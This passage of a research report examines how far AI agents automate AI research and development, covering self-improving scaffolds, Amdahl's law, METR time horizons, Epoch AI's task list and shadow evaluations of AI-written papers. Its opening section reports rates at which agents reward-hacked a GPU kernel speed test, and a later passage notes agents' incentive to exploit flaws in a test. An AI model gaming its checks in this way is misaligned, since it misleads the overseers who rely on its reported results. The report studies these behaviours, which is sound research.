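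### Less reward hacking

A loop that selects agents for high scores could easily favour agents that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a graphics chip. Each agent tried to make kernels run faster in an isolated speed test. They then put the kernels into the training code of three kinds of model and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They counted it as reward hacking when speed improved in the isolated test without a corresponding benefit in training.

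The original agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, the version from step 47 in 39%, and the final version in 32%. The human-built agent did it in 39%. Kernel writing was not among the selection tasks, and the loop did not select for honesty. The rate may have fallen because the public scores that guide an agent are separate from the private grades that decide whether it survives, so a trick that works only on the public score does not help it survive. One of the rewrites also added a reminder to every coding prompt that solutions would be tested on unseen data. The experiment does not show which changes lowered the rate.

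The sample is small. The fall is from 21 cases to 12, and the final agent beats the human-built one by only three cases. Nearly a third of its apparent successes still failed in real training code. That error rate would be serious in a loop that built on its own results without further checks.

### Faster training code

AI systems can speed up AI development directly by improving the code that trains models. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the changes that score well on a fixed automatic evaluator. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one matrix-multiplication routine for training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The routine must have taken up about a twentieth of that time. Saving 1% on a very large training run is valuable, but it makes little difference to when the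 next model is ready.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is a much smaller system that anyone with a suitable graphics chip can run. A coding agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for up to five minutes and checks how well it predicts unseen text. It keeps the edit if the result improves and reverts it otherwise. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which cut the time needed to reach the quality of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours according to the newsletter article *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

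Karpathy had already tuned the script by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed. They also carried over to a larger model, which makes it less likely that the agent had merely exploited chance variation in five-minute runs. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another open-source project, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. The agent itself did not change. It improved models far weaker than the one it ran on, so the gains could not feed back into the next round of experiments.

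Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from a similar task that the company repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

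This is good evidence that successive models have become much better at a well-defined optimisation task, but it does not isolate the effect of size. The two models come from different generations and may differ in training data and post-training as well as size, and Anthropic does not give the number of weights. To test size alone, the company would have to compare models of different sizes trained in the same way, as Song and colleagues did within the Qwen and Llama families.

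The 52-fold figure also does not indicate how much faster Anthropic can train its own models. Anthropic cautions that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A small script may contain a lot of waste, while engineers have usually removed the obvious waste from production code long before an agent sees it. The 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on Gemini's training better indicates how much one faster routine contributes to a mature system.

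### Whether stronger models gain more

Scaffold experiments rarely isolate model size, but they offer some evidence that more capable models gain relatively more. *MetaRSI / RSI2* introduces MetaRSI-v1, a system in which a model diagnoses its own failures and then changes its scaffold, its training data and, where possible, its weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, one round raised the score of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights from 23.6% to 31.9%. The average score of six frontier models rose from 80.0% to 87.3%, although the system could not change their weights.

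The Qwen model and the frontier models gained a similar number of points, but the Qwen model closed 11% of its gap to a perfect score and the frontier models closed 37%. As in self-training, much of this difference arises because the stronger models started with a smaller gap. They still eliminated a larger share of their failures, which were presumably harder to fix.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng note that the Self-Taught Optimizer, an earlier system that rewrites its own code-improving program, worked with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. *RSIFlow* (2026) compares three models as the agent that makes the improvements. Between the third and fifth rounds of a programming test, the score rose by 12.8% with the best model and by 6.1% and 4.3% with the others. The paper attributes the difference to stronger models making better use of accumulated feedback, but results from three models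 on one benchmark are not enough to establish this.

When Srikanth and colleagues chose a model for AIDE²'s inner loop, Gemini 3 Flash matched or slightly beat more expensive models because each task had a fixed dollar budget, which let the cheaper model make more attempts. A developer with limited experiment compute may therefore get more from many attempts by a weaker model than from a few by the best one.

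### Testing the improved agent as an improver

All these systems produced better software, but showing whether an improved agent is also a better improver requires a swap test, which gives the original and improved agents the same starting software and budget. The DGM's developers instead compared the full system with a version in which the original agent made every edit. The full system did better, which suggests that letting the improver change helps. But the two runs soon had different agents to edit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the improver's skill.

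The DGM relies on the idea that a better programmer is also better at editing its own code. This is plausible for programming tasks, though Chen, Zhu and Zheng point to evidence that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how well its descendants do. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea outside programming. They used DGM agents that had evolved on two other tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for robots, to improve an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The median gain over 50 attempts was zero.

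In the DGM, people wrote the diagnostic step and no agent can change it. Zhang and colleagues built a system that removes this restriction by using "hyperagents", which combine the part that solves tasks and the part that makes improvements in one editable program. They let hyperagents evolve on the same two tasks, then gave the original and evolved improvers 50 attempts each to improve the same mathematics grader. The original improver achieved a median gain of zero, and the evolved one raised accuracy by 62 percentage points. The evolved improver had acquired a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track which changes had helped.

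Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count *Hyperagents* as a true test of an improved improver, because its transfer experiment moved the evolved task-solving part along with the improver. The November 2026 version of *Hyperagents* separates the two, and its result is among the clearest so far, though it overstates the difference in skill. The original grader scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the 62-point gain must come from fixing the format. The advantage also shrank over longer runs in which the improver could keep changing. After 200 rounds, systems that began with evolved hyperagents reached 64% and those that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

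*MetaRSI / RSI2* describes a similar test with a less extreme starting point. The researchers made two copies of a system after one round of improvement. The original improver raised one copy's average score on four benchmarks by 4.9 points, and an updated improver raised the other's by 7.2 points with the same budget. The researchers counted the resources used to update the improver separately, so the result does not show that the update was worth those resources.

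In the AIDE² study, Srikanth and colleagues used the version from step 47 to run the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent in that role. Each ran three times for 50 steps, starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built agent, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers call the test inconclusive. They did not test the original research agent in the same role, so the evolved agent may be better at improving agents than its ancestor without surpassing Weco's best human-built agent.

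| System | Improvers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | Original and evolved, 50 attempts each | Gains of 0 and 62 points |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Original and updated, equal budgets | Gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| AIDE² | Human-built and evolved, 50 steps each | Final grades of 0.782 and 0.780 |
| Anthropic's script test | Successive Claude models, same script | Speed-ups of about 3 and 52 times |

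Anthropic's test belongs in this comparison because every model starts from the same script. It shows a large increase in the models' skill at improving code on one narrow task, although Anthropic does not say whether each model had the same time or computing budget. The more important difference is that Anthropic's staff built the later models, with growing help from the earlier ones, and the test can't measure how much of the increase came from that help.

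Chen, Zhu and Zheng found four claims of a better improver that were backed by a swap test. The improved version won in three, including MetaRSI-v1, and results for the fourth, the Self-Taught Optimizer, were mixed. One of the three wins is less secure because a single model acted as agent, judge and optimiser. In that case, scores rose when models did the judging but stayed flat on two benchmarks that ran the code. *RSIFlow* adds another favourable result, since later versions of its improver did better than earlier ones when given the same initial agent.

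An improver can get better, at least in some settings, but the longest of these records suggests that the gains don't then accelerate. Over five rounds, MetaRSI-v1 gained 26.2 points in total with an updated improver and 20.7 without one. Its gain per round fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth with the updates, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without them. The gains of the six frontier models also shrank, from 7.3 points to 2.8 and then 1.2 in successive rounds.

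Part of the slowdown again comes from the ceiling on benchmark scores. *MetaRSI / RSI2* offers another explanation, that without new information from outside, such a loop can only rearrange and reinforce abilities the model already has. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement also slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish.

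The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators respond by letting the evaluator evolve with the agent. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference. But Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that its evolved agent for writing proofs beat a human-engineered one only when the judging panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

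## The tasks that make up AI research and development

In experiments, AI agents have improved scaffolds, kernels and training scripts, but these are a small part of what an AI company works on. Its staff also choose research directions, collect data, keep large clusters of chips running, interpret ambiguous results and decide what goes into the next model.

### Epoch AI's task list

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. Their standard source in the United States is O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 jobs, but it is too coarse to describe AI research and development. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed for that job, to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", would cover almost anything an AI engineer does.

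In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. It contains over sixty tasks in six phases, drawn from earlier literature and the group's own brainstorming. The group split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. One change, such as adding worked physics problems to a model's training data, can illustrate all six phases.

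In the *decide* phase, people choose what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. For example, they choose the next experiment, decide whether to commit a large amount of compute to a project, and judge whether to spend experiment compute on physics when another team could use it. In the *design* phase, they produce research ideas and engineering specifications, such as how many physics problems to add, how hard they should be, and which unchanged model to compare the result with.

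The *build* phase produces code and datasets. Here that means writing the experiment code, then generating and filtering the physics problems. In the *run* phase, staff monitor training and evaluation runs and fix the ones that go wrong, keep the clusters working and in use, and keep the user-facing service stable.

In the *analyze* phase, people study experiments, models, deployment and outside research. If a physics score rises, they have to find out whether the cause was the new problems, chance, or test questions that had slipped into the training data. Finally, they *communicate* findings, feedback, status and decisions, for example in a memo summarising the key takeaways.

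*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the list includes research decisions but omits safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents.

Epoch AI also rated how far the AI of mid-2026 automated each task, on this scale:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | None |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
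| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

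Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. The middle of the scale also covers different kinds of change. Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation* distinguishes automation that makes a worker more productive from "deskilling", which lets someone with less skill do the task. A rating of 3 could describe an expert who works twice as fast or a newcomer who can now do an expert's job. Deskilling would matter more to a company short of experts.

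Another problem is that the list follows the way people do research, and AI systems may do it differently. Epoch AI gives the example of the summary memo, which AI systems may not need if they can pass information to each other another way. A low rating for memo-writing would then make people look more necessary than they are. New tasks may also appear. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that people may spend more time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly.

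### How far AI has taken over the work

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic rated its own work on Epoch AI's scale. Pistillo and colleagues report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and no measured part was fully autonomous, so at least 64% was at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

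*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude researched how staff carried out these tasks and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution. The sample also probably missed work that leaves no written trace, such as considering an idea for five minutes and rejecting it.

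Pistillo and colleagues point out that a company-wide average can hide a closed loop, in which AI leads every task in one line of research while people stay involved in most of the others. For example, a group of agents that chose its own kernel experiments, ran them and adopted the results would barely raise the average, but it would already be improving AI software with little human help. They therefore want companies to report ratings for each category and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

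OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used Epoch AI's list to sort the tokens from its research staff's coding agents by type of work. Usage grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January and kept growing, and use for technical help and for monitoring runs also rose notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August.

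The share of tokens spent on a task does not measure the task's value to the research. An agent might write 200,000 tokens of code to compare two training recipes, and a person might then choose one for the next model in a single sentence, a decision that could commit weeks of computing on a large cluster. Failed attempts also use tokens, and an agent monitoring a training run can keep producing tokens even when nothing goes wrong. Planning's small share of tokens has at least three possible explanations: agents plan badly, staff prefer not to delegate planning, or plans are short.

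Other evidence shows that the third explanation is not sufficient on its own. OpenAI says its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Anthropic found a similar division of labor among general users of its coding tool, Claude Code. In a typical session, people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

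The line between the two is moving, however. Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A junior employee fixes a specific fault, a more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents in one Anthropic project designed every experiment themselves, and the only meaningful role left for people was setting the direction.

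### What makes a task easier to automate

The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected the first advances to be in coding. They saw reasoning, novelty and reliability as the difficult parts.

Four features explain much of why some tasks are automated before others. A clear goal lets a verifier score each attempt. Fast, cheap feedback allows many attempts. Digital tools let an agent act without waiting for a person to do physical work. Finally, some tasks depend little on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down and models therefore can't easily learn from text.

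*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) scored 19,000 tasks from O\*NET on a similar set of features, including tacit knowledge and the abundance of data. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. The high score for management fits poorly with how little planning OpenAI's agents do. But the index estimates which tasks AI could take over, while a company's records also depend on which tasks its managers are willing to hand over.

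Writing a GPU kernel has all four features. The new kernel must produce the same output as the old one in less time, and a computer can often check the output and the speed within minutes. Documentation and working examples are plentiful. Even so, a kernel can pass these checks without speeding up real training, as some did in the AIDE² experiments.

Monitoring a large training run is just as digital, since an agent can read the same charts and logs as an engineer. Many faults, such as a machine that stops responding, are easy to recognise, but others are ambiguous. If the model's prediction error suddenly jumps, the run may recover by itself, or engineers may need to restart it from an earlier saved copy of the model. Waiting could waste days of computing, while going back discards finished work. Trying both to learn which is right is usually too expensive at full scale.

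Chan and colleagues say this work relies on heuristics and on-the-fly interventions, and in March 2026 they found only limited data on how well AI could help with it. OpenAI's token counts show that agents have since taken on much more monitoring, but the counts don't measure how good the agents' judgement is when the signs are unclear.

Choosing what to scale up is the hardest of the three to automate. A team might have three promising training recipes but only enough compute for one large run. It wants the best possible next model, judged on many abilities as well as cost and safety. Results from small models may not carry over to a large one, it can take months to fully assess the chosen recipe, and the team never finds out what the other two would have achieved. There are few completed examples to learn from, and companies keep most of them private. People rely on research judgement,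 which is the ability to choose promising questions, trust the right results and abandon dead ends.

AI can still do parts of this. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This is a step towards deciding how to use a company's largest cluster, though choosing between two given ideas is a much narrower task. Epoch AI listed the tasks that need this kind of "taste" in more detail because people seem to disagree about them.

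A company can also make a task easier to automate. If it found a low-compute test on small models that reliably predicted the results of large ones, choosing a training recipe would become more like writing a kernel, because agents could check each attempt without training a large model. Agents that optimised for that test would then have an incentive to exploit its flaws.

### Amdahl's law and the remaining tasks

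If 80% of a project becomes ten times faster and the rest does not change, the whole project becomes only about 3.6 times faster. The rule behind this figure is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Let p be the share of the original time that speeds up, and s the number of times faster that share becomes. Then

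overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].

With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, and 1/0.28 is about 3.6. The part that did not change used to take a fifth of the time and now takes 71% of it. Faster agents would not help much, because even if they finished their part instantly the project would be only five times faster. Extending automation to more of the work has a larger effect:

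| Share of the original time that speeds up | Speed-up if that share is 10 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Each additional share of the work that is automated brings a bigger gain than the one before. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to put growing pressure on companies to automate the decisions that people still make, especially when a competitor might do so first.

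Anthropic has already seen the effect of this law. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

The p in the formula is a share of time, so a share of tasks or tokens can't replace it. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. In practice, a researcher can have agents working on one project while another project waits for a decision. This raises total output, but if every project still needs a fifth of the human time it used to, the same staff can complete at most five times as many projects. Dropping a task that AI systems don't need, such as the memo, would raise that limit, and extra checking of the agents' work would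 lower it.

### Chips, power and physical data

Some delays in AI research come from computing time. A training experiment that needs three days on a particular cluster takes three days no matter who wrote the code. OpenAI expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. In an interview cited by Pistillo and colleagues, the AI researcher Noam Brown said that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than AI companies make today.

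Epoch AI's task list includes keeping chips running but not making them or supplying their power. *AI in 2030*, also by Epoch AI, examines hardware, energy, data and investment as separate inputs to AI progress. It argues that current growth in all four could feasibly continue to 2030, but counts shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Of these inputs, chip design is probably the easiest for AI to help with, because engineers do most of it in software and can test circuits in simulation. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit, and the company adopted the change for an upcoming chip. Such gains reach AI research slowly, because companies must first manufacture and install the new chips.

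In manufacturing, AI can help find defects and adjust machine settings, but it can't do much to shorten the years it takes to build a new chip factory. Similarly, software can forecast power demand and move computing jobs to times when electricity is plentiful, but new capacity requires power stations, transformers and transmission lines. Much of this work is construction and maintenance, which Schaal ranks among the least exposed to AI.

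The need for data from the physical world limits some kinds of AI research more than others. An agent working to improve a model's arithmetic can generate as many problems as it needs and check the answers by computer. To improve a model's predictions about new materials, an agent can plan the experiments and analyse the measurements, but a person or a robot still has to make the samples.

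## How AI agents perform on research tasks

Tests with a fixed task, budget and scoring rule measure AI agents' ability more directly than a company's records do. Agents do very well when a computer can check the answer and much worse when an expert has to judge it, though expert-judged tests are rarer and cover fewer cases.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task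 length. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

If an agent has a horizon of two hours and b is 1, its chance of success is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, on an eight-hour task and 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, on a 30-minute task. A user who needs an 80% success rate can therefore rely on the agent only for tasks of up to 30 minutes.

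The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. An agent also does not have an even chance of completing every task as long as its horizon. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

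### Results on checkable tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase per year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

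Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. This fits Anthropic's training-script test, where Claude sped up the script far more than a skilled person did. However, the people METR tested start with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. Long comparisons with people are also scarce. METR (2026) noted in July that most good benchmarks for improving training algorithms have either no human score or only a score after 8 or 40 hours of work.

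In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier results while allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applies to the new tasks, a measured horizon of 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. The trend could also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, because the times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

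The other reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), estimated that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. A doubling of the time horizon can therefore reflect different amounts of improvement depending on where it starts. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could take much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects comparisons with older models, because the leading ones passed 30 minutes by early 2025, and above that the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular.

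### From test tasks to company tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most professional work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do half of an AI researcher's three-day assignments. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than they do on automatic tests.

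The difference can be large on OpenAI's own research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. That would put the 50% horizon for this work at no more than about three hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on another index, so some of the gap may come from that step. Some may also come from differences between the people whose time is used to measure task length. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer three hours might take one of METR's testers several days.

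In OpenAI's tasks, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model for its users. This split doesn't quite match the one between checkable and uncheckable work, because a computer can test inference code. To write that code, though, the agent first has to understand a large existing system. The result for training runs is more encouraging for automation, but it does not show how agents handle ambiguous faults.

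### Designing an evaluation

METR's November update also included tasks where feedback is slow or unclear. In one, agents designed new evaluations of AI models, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

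However, the models are improving at evaluation design. A year ago METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar". The bar is presumably lower than practical usefulness, since otherwise this rating would conflict with the finding above.

Designing evaluations is directly relevant to recursive self-improvement because an evaluation is a verifier. The designer has to decide what a high score should require and anticipate how a model might get one without the ability being tested. An open-ended loop, which sets its own standards, would have to produce good evaluations, and METR's result suggests that people still have to supply them.

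Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because grading takes up researchers' time. METR can check thousands of attempts at a programming task automatically, but a researcher has to read each proposed evaluation and think about whether it would work.

### Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one

In April 2026 Anthropic reported on a project in which agents worked on a problem in AI safety. If future models become better than people at some tasks, people will have to train them with imperfect feedback. Researchers study this by having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The weak model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the strong model trains on those labels. Researchers hope the strong model learns what the weak model was trying to teach without learning its mistakes.

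The measure has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of the weak model alone, and the ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the distance it recovers:

gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that recovered 23% of the gap would score 64.6%, and one that recovered 97% would score 79.4%.

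Anthropic reports that two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97%. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments. They worked for a total of 800 hours, and the compute cost about $18,000.

The agents clearly did better, but they also worked more hours. Two people working ordinary weeks would have spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, and it is unclear how much more they would have achieved with more time. A company may still prefer the agents, because they cost about $22 per hour of work and it would not need to hire anyone.

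People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the project was more like a checkable task than its subject suggests. The agents never had to decide whether recovering the gap was the right goal or whether the score measured it properly. They could try an idea, see the score and try another. Anthropic presented this as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish, but a later, more sceptical study classed it with tests that a verifier scores automatically.

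The result also did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic deploys. A long search to improve one score can find methods that suit the particular small models and datasets in the experiment, and this may have happened here. The changes made by Karpathy's agent transferred better to a larger model, but both of its models were tiny by current standards.

### Choosing the next step

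Anthropic also tested a narrower form of research judgement, the choice of what to try next. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a moment when the researcher went in an unproductive direction before getting back on track. It then showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposed step or the researcher's was better.

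Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the human choice had turned out badly. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice in 51% of them, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64% by April 2026. Because the sample included only bad human choices, a model could improve on many of them and still make worse choices than the humans overall.

Anthropic ran the comparison on another 127 moments in which the researcher had chosen well. There the model's suggestion won only about 20% of the time. An overall rate depends on how often researchers go wrong. If they do so at a share q of all moments, and the two samples are typical of bad and good choices, then

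overall rate = 0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q).

| Share of moments when the researcher chooses badly | How often the model's step is better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24% |
| 25% | 31% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 68% | 50% |

The model would do better than skilled researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is rough because the way the samples were selected distorts both numbers. The judge had information that the human's step had failed in the first sample and worked in the second. Nobody carried out the model's suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results. The judge was also a Claude model assessing ideas from other Claude models, and it may have been biased toward their reasoning.

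The rise from 51% to 64% over time is more informative than the 64% alone. Every model faced the same 129 moments, so how the moments were selected can't easily explain why a newer model did better than an older one. The rise amounts to about 17 moments, which is a modest sample but a fair sign of progress. Anthropic calls the result an early signal and says the moments do not allow a like-for-like comparison with human judgement.

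A system with this ability could already be useful even if it were no better than researchers. It could suggest an alternative whenever a researcher seemed stuck, and those moments would be more like the ones in the first sample. The researcher would still have to recognise which suggestions to take.

### Shadow evaluations

None of these tests requires an agent to produce a worthwhile answer to a research question. Some developers have tried to test this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025 Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality, however. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the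 accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a method they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then had the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

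They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model that makes predictions from tables has drifted beyond what the model can handle. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate funds for GPUs, and open web access.

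Both sets of authors rejected the results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data-drift paper scored 1. They found the choice of data poorly justified, the conclusions unsupported and the writing nearly impossible to follow.

The agents handled the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this did not happen. The researchers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

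The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas did not work. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data-drift agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on data with artificial shifts. It still had about 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

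A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts without seeing the rest of the work, and across 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. Its reviews contained many of the objections that the human authors later made, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

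Kirgis and colleagues suggest that there may be a gap between judging research and producing it, similar to the generation-verification gap in self-training. If AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training. The experiment can't show whether they can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

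The researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agent's scaffold after two pilot runs. It drew broad conclusions from single examples and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems. AIDE² did much better at rewriting a research agent, but it had a numerical score for every version, while Claude Fable 5 had only a log of what had gone wrong.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could be another source of bias. They published the reviews, along with the agent's logs for the paper that is now public, so that others can check their interpretation. A rerun of the data-drift question with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's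 own coding agent, is evidence that the problem was not specific to one model or scaffold. That agent found a dataset with real shifts, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and still contributed nothing new.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the agents, because they had six days while the authors had months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents did not use the time they had. The instructions also required a paper and offered no way to report a failed attempt, which may have encouraged the negative conclusions.

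The Into the Unknown benchmark asks AI agents to write a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that nine agents produced 135 papers, which a GPT-6 model judged in three successive stages. Only 21 passed the first stage, research integrity, which covers matters such as whether the numbers in the text match the recorded results. None passed all three. Failing one criterion fails the whole stage, so a paper that failed may still have some value. But the results suggest that a company could not yet build on such work without checking it.

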